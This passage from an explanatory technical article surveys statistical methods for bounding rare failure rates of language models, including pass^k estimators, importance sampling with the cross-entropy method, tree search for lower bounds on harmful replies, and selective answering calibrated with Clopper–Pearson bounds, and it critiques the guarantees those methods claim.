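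C(s, k)/C(n, k),

which is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. Suppose that an agent succeeds on a task 90% of the time. Its chance of five successes in a row is 59%. By their formula, an estimate of that chance from 20 attempts has a standard error of 23 percentage points, compared with 7 points for the estimate of the 90%. Averaging over many tasks reduces the error, but a figure for one task is close to useless at this depth.

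A simpler estimate is (s/n)ᵏ, which tends to be too high. Li and colleagues plot this version because the unbiased one is zero for any task with fewer than k successes. With k = 20, a task with 19 successes in 20 attempts counts as 0.95²⁰, or 36% of a success. They therefore report 17.6% for Kimi-K3, although it passed only 13.4% of the tasks all 20 times.

Milletarì and Kundu also simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. The standard error of the average success rate was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gave 2.5 points, about 2.9 times too small. This calculation ignores the correlation between repeated answers to the same task, which also reduces the effective number of trials.

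Here too, a perfect record gives an estimated standard error of zero, but Milletarì and Kundu warn that this doesn't prove the agent always succeeds. Claude Opus 5 passed 241 of the 507 tasks all 20 times. For any one of those 241 tasks, taken alone, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 13.9%.

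## Methods that measure rare failures with fewer trials

The assistant's 300 correct answers put its failure rate below 0.99%, and lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 2,700 more. It takes so many because the formula uses only the count of right and wrong answers. Testers often know more, such as which queries cause trouble, what probability the model gave to each word it wrote, or how confident it was in an answer. Several recent methods use this information to measure failure rates with fewer runs.

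### Sampling where the failures are

Importance sampling means testing the queries most likely to fail more often than they occur in use, then giving each of their failures less weight. Suppose an assistant fails only on one kind of query, which makes up a tenth of its traffic, and gets 10% of those wrong. A tester who draws 300 ordinary queries can expect three failures, which gives an estimated failure rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.57 percentage points.

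Suppose the tester instead draws 90% of the queries from the weak kind and 10% from the ordinary mix. The weak kind then makes up 91% of the test but only 10% of use, so each of its failures counts as 10/91, or about 0.11, of a failure. The tester can expect about 27 failures, which count as three, and the estimate is again 1%. But the standard error falls to 0.18 points, because a count of 27 varies less, relative to its size, than a count of three. Ordinary sampling would need about 3,000 queries to reach the same standard error.

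In general, if a query z has probability P(z) in use and Q(z) in the test, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) × the sum of P(z)/Q(z) over the queries that failed.

Over many tests, this averages out to the true failure rate as long as every query that can fail has some chance of appearing under Q.

Kim and colleagues use this method when nobody knows beforehand where the failures are. They used nine templates like the juggler problem, each with slots for names and numbers that give roughly 100,000 versions. The failures of the three small models they tested were concentrated on a few values, as with the juggler's fraction of 2/7. In a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of the errors by Qwen2.5-Math-7B were on versions with one part water. In those versions, the model tended to convert cups into teaspoons for no reason. In a harvest problem, 81% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite were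 on fields of size 35.

Their algorithm, the cross-entropy method, finds these values in rounds:

1. Make every value of every slot equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of problems, run the model and keep the ones it got wrong.
3. For each slot, calculate what share of the failures had each value, using the weights P/Q to undo any oversampling.
4. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares, and go back to step 2, for ten rounds in all.
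5. Mix in between 10% and 50% of ordinary sampling, and estimate the failure rate with the formula above.

The juggler's fraction has 31 possible values, so 2/7 appears in 3.2% of the problems at first. If 82% of the failures in every round have that value, its share of the problems rises to 11% after one round and 55% after ten. The ordinary sampling in step 5 keeps every version of the problem possible and limits the weights. If 10% of the problems are drawn this way, no failure can have a weight above 10.

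Kim and colleagues measured the saving by calculating how many ordinary samples would give an interval of the same width. The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on the harvest problem, and no other combination of model and template exceeded about 17-fold. The method saved almost nothing where failures were common, as on a popcorn problem that Gemini got wrong 2.6% of the time.

The 156-fold figure also depends on an unusual definition of failure. Each trial takes a majority vote of 16 answers to the same problem. With eight answers per vote, the saving on the harvest problem was about threefold, and with four there was hardly any. Voting removes occasional errors and leaves the versions of the problem that the model nearly always gets wrong, which are easier to find. But most users get only one answer. If a model gets a problem wrong on 20% of attempts, always with the same wrong answer,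 a 16-answer vote fails only about 0.7% of the time. Gemini's estimated failure rate on the harvest problem was 0.87% with four answers per vote and 0.095% with 16, so neither figure measures how often a single answer is wrong.

Importance sampling can mislead when the search has missed a weakness. Suppose the assistant also fails on 10% of a second kind of query, so that p is 2%, and the tester runs the same skewed test as before. Only about three of the 300 queries are of the second kind, and there is a 74% chance that the assistant fails on none of them. The tester then reports a failure rate of about 1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6% to 1.4%. In the other 26% of tests, each failure on the second kind of query counts as ten failures and adds 3.3 percentage points to the estimate. The estimates average 2% over many tests, but most of the intervals don't include 2%.

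Kim and colleagues checked for this problem by repeating each estimate 100 times and counting a saving only if about 99% of their 99% intervals contained the right value. They could do this because they had already run the models on all the versions. A tester who wants to avoid running them all cannot tell which settings would pass the check.

### No failures in a million evaluations

Ten of the 27 combinations of model and template produced no failures in votes of eight answers. The algorithm cannot use a batch without failures to adjust its sampling, so it keeps sampling every value equally often, which is ordinary sampling. For these cases, Kim and colleagues report a Clopper–Pearson interval from 0 to 0.00053%. This is the two-sided 99% interval for a million independent trials without a failure, since 1 − 0.005^(1/1,000,000) is 0.00053%.

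The million evaluations were not independent. To save computing, Kim and colleagues stored 16 to 40 answers to each version, depending on the model, and drew the votes at random from them. A million evaluations therefore use each of the 100,000 or so versions about ten times, and redrawing the same answers adds no information. Qwen had no failures on a problem about placing eggs on trays. Its 16 stored answers per version are enough for one 16-answer vote on each without reusing any, or about 100,000 votes in total. This gives an upper limit of 0.0053%, ten times the reported figure. The result is still impressive, but it applies only to votes on a single arithmetic template.

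After an error-free run, a skewed test helps only if the tester trusts the knowledge used to skew it. Suppose the assistant had answered all 300 queries of the skewed test correctly. If the tester is certain that no other kind of query ever fails, the upper bound on the failure rate in use is 0.11%, about a ninth of the usual bound. Otherwise, the tester has to account for the other kinds being ten times as common in use as in the test, and the bound rises to 9.9%.

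### Adding up the probabilities of bad answers

A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate how likely an answer is without waiting for it to appear, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a model starts its reply to a prompt with a certain word once in 1,000 times, and after that word completes a forbidden phrase once in 50 times. The phrase then has a probability of 1 in 50,000. A tester would have to sample 50,000 replies on average to see it once, but can calculate its probability in two steps.

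Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of possible replies to one prompt, in which each branch is a partial reply that splits with each further token. Whenever the judge labels a branch harmful, they add its probability to a running total. These branches don't overlap, and any harmful branch the search misses would only have increased the total, so the total is a lower bound on the prompt's true failure probability. This bound holds with certainty instead of 95% confidence.

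The tree is too large to search completely, so the program needs a guide. Nazeri and colleagues collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to the prompt and compare the model's average internal activity on the two groups. The search then favours branches that are probable and whose activity resembles that of the harmful replies. If the guide is poor, the search finds fewer harmful replies and the bound is lower but still correct.

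One experiment compared sampling with search on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, using a prompt that asked for dangerous information. A list of forbidden phrases determined which answers counted as failures, and each method could generate 1,000 tokens. At temperature 1.0, sampling found no failures, so the Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure rate ran from 0 to 5.2%. The search showed that the failure probability was at least 4 in 10 million. If users sent that prompt a million times a day, the model would fail at least once every two or three days on average.

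The same kind of experiment with Microsoft's Phi-4 gave a lower bound of about 2 in 100 trillion. Even at a million prompts a day, a failure rate that low would produce one failure in about 120,000 years. The upper limit was as high as 26% because the token budget allowed only about a dozen sampled replies. The search proves that Phi-4's failure probability is above zero, as expected for a model that samples its words, but doesn't show whether it is high enough to matter.

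An upper bound would instead require adding up the probabilities of the replies known to be good. This works if the reply is a single letter, as in a multiple-choice test, because the model computes the probability of every possible reply in one step. With replies of 128 tokens, there are far too many good ones to check, and each has a tiny probability, so the ones a program could check would account for almost none of the total probability.

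The search also needs a judge whose "harmful" label stays the same whatever the model writes next. That suits forbidden content better than factual mistakes, which a model can correct later in the same reply. The bound is only as meaningful as the judge's labels. For example, one reply that counted as harmful warned that the activity was illegal and then named a common networking package. The method requires access to the model's probabilities and internal activity, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

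For the assistant, this kind of search could not lower the 0.99% bound.

### Answering only when confident

Another way to reduce failures is to let the model decline questions when its uncertainty is above a cut-off. The tester then bounds the error rate among the questions it does answer. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets the cut-off using calibration questions with known answers. The model answers all of them, and a program scores the model's uncertainty about each answer, for example from how evenly it spreads probability over the options. For each possible cut-off, the tester counts the accepted answers and the errors among them, and calculates the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate. The model then uses the loosest cut-off whose bound is below the target.

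Suppose the target is an error rate of at most 5%, and a calibration test of 400 questions gives these results:

| Most confident answers accepted | Errors among them | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 3 | 3.8% |
| 250 | 6 | 4.7% |
| 300 | 9 | 5.2% |
| 400 | 24 | 8.3% |

The tester would choose the cut-off that accepts 250 answers. The model would then decline about three in eight questions, and its error rate on the rest would probably be below 5%.

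With this method, Qwen2.5-14B kept 85% of its correct answers on a set of common-sense questions at a target error rate of 15%, compared with 49% for an earlier method. Wang and colleagues averaged these figures over 100 random splits of the questions into calibration and test halves, and counted a split as 0% kept if its test error exceeded the target. The average error stayed below the target for all the models. This doesn't confirm the method's guarantee that at least 95% of calibrations will meet the target, because the average can be below the target even if more than 5% of calibrations exceed it.

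The guarantee has a gap, because a Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for one cut-off chosen in advance. Here the tester tries many and keeps the loosest that passes, which may have passed by luck. Wang and colleagues argue that no correction is necessary because the error rate usually rises as the cut-off loosens, so their formula requires every stricter cut-off to pass too. No cut-off can meet that requirement, because a cut-off strict enough to accept only one answer has an upper bound of at least 95% on its error rate. The implementation they describe instead takes the loosest cut-off that passes. A sound version would start from a fixed cut-off that accepts enough answers, loosen it in steps fixed beforehand, and stop at the first cut-off that fails.

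*Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) uses the same scan over cut-offs but explicitly claims no guarantee for the result. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) fixes its cut-offs beforehand and divides the 5% chance of error among them, as a company should when it picks the best of several versions of its assistant. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact case where a related rule, which also takes the loosest passing cut-off, exceeds its promised error rate.

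*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) measures how much the correction reduces the share of answers on which a judge gives a verdict. The judge is a calibrated language model that decides whether another model's answers are right. If it is unsure, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still unsure, it gives no verdict. The table shows the share of answers on which Qwen3-8B gave a verdict, for trivia questions and for Natural Questions, a harder set based on real web searches.

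| Target error rate | Trivia, uncorrected | Trivia, corrected | Natural Questions, uncorrected | Natural Questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 63% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| 15% | 91% | 64% | 24% | 0% |
| 20% | 100% | 93% | 82% | 5% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The correction is severe because 1,000 calibration questions with two uncertainty scores each give up to a million pairs of cut-offs. With the 5% divided among a million pairs, an error-free set must contain at least 76 accepted verdicts, instead of 14, to meet a 20% target. Badshah and colleagues consider this far too strict, since neighbouring cut-offs accept nearly the same answers, and they use the uncorrected version for their main results. Only the corrected version has a proof, but the uncorrected version's error rate on new questions stayed below the target in these tests, at 18%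 for Natural Questions with a target of 20%.

The targets are also much higher than the failure rates that concern the assistant's tester. At a 5% target, the judge gave almost no verdicts on the harder questions, with or without the correction. Another language model labeled the answers right or wrong by comparing them with a reference. When Badshah and colleagues required an exact text match instead, a larger judge with a 15% target went from giving verdicts on 56% of Natural Questions to giving none.

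*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) applies Clopper–Pearson to a different failure, the chance that none of several sampled answers is right. It finds the smallest number of samples for which the upper bound on this chance meets the target, and gives no guarantee if even the largest number allowed is not enough. A second step removes doubtful answers, but sometimes removes all the right ones. With limits of 5% for the first step and 10% for the second, the combined limit is 14.5%. In tests on trivia questions with five models, the final sets contained no right answer for 12.5% to 13.8% of questions. Users get a set of answers instead of one, and still have to work out which is right. For Llama 3.1 8B, the second step reduced the average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5.

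Declining questions cannot improve the bound from an error-free run. If the assistant answered only the 150 of its 300 questions on which it was most confident, all correctly, the upper bound would be 2.0%. Selective answering helps when the test contains errors and the confidence signal can distinguish them from correct answers. To claim an error rate below 0.1% among accepted answers, the tester would still need 2,995 accepted answers without an error.

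### When the extra knowledge is wrong

| | Importance sampling | Tree search | Selective answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the method measures | Average failure rate over a known mix of queries | Lower bound on one prompt's failure probability | Upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers |
| Guarantee | Approximate interval around an estimate | Certain, given the judge's labels | 95% confidence, if the tester corrects for trying many cut-offs |
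| Extra knowledge | Where failures occur | Which partial replies lead to harm | How confidence relates to correctness |
| Result if that knowledge is poor | The estimate can be far too low, with a narrow interval | The bound is valid but close to zero | The model declines most questions |

A poor guide is therefore most dangerous in importance sampling, where it gives the tester a precise but wrong estimate. With the other two methods, the tester can see that the result is uninformative.

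Another weakness of selective answering is that it assumes future questions will resemble the calibration questions. Small changes may do little harm. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later, when most of the top results had changed, and the judge's error rate still met every target. A change in the mix of questions is more serious. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) calibrated a single cut-off for all questions, with a target error rate of 10%. When the proportions of different kinds of question shifted moderately, the error rate exceeded that target in up to 47% of trials, because the cut-off accepted too many wrong answers on the harder kinds.

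Salem and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each group of questions and divide the 5% among the groups. Small groups are a problem because a group needs at least 29 accepted answers without an error to meet a 10% target, or 44 if the tester divides the 5% among five groups. With separate cut-offs, two of the three models met the limit in all 500 trials on a set of school science questions, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. Salem and colleagues note that no violations in 500 trials is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%, which follows from the rule of three. Since the trials resampled the same questions, the 0.6% figure applies only to repeated draws from this data set.
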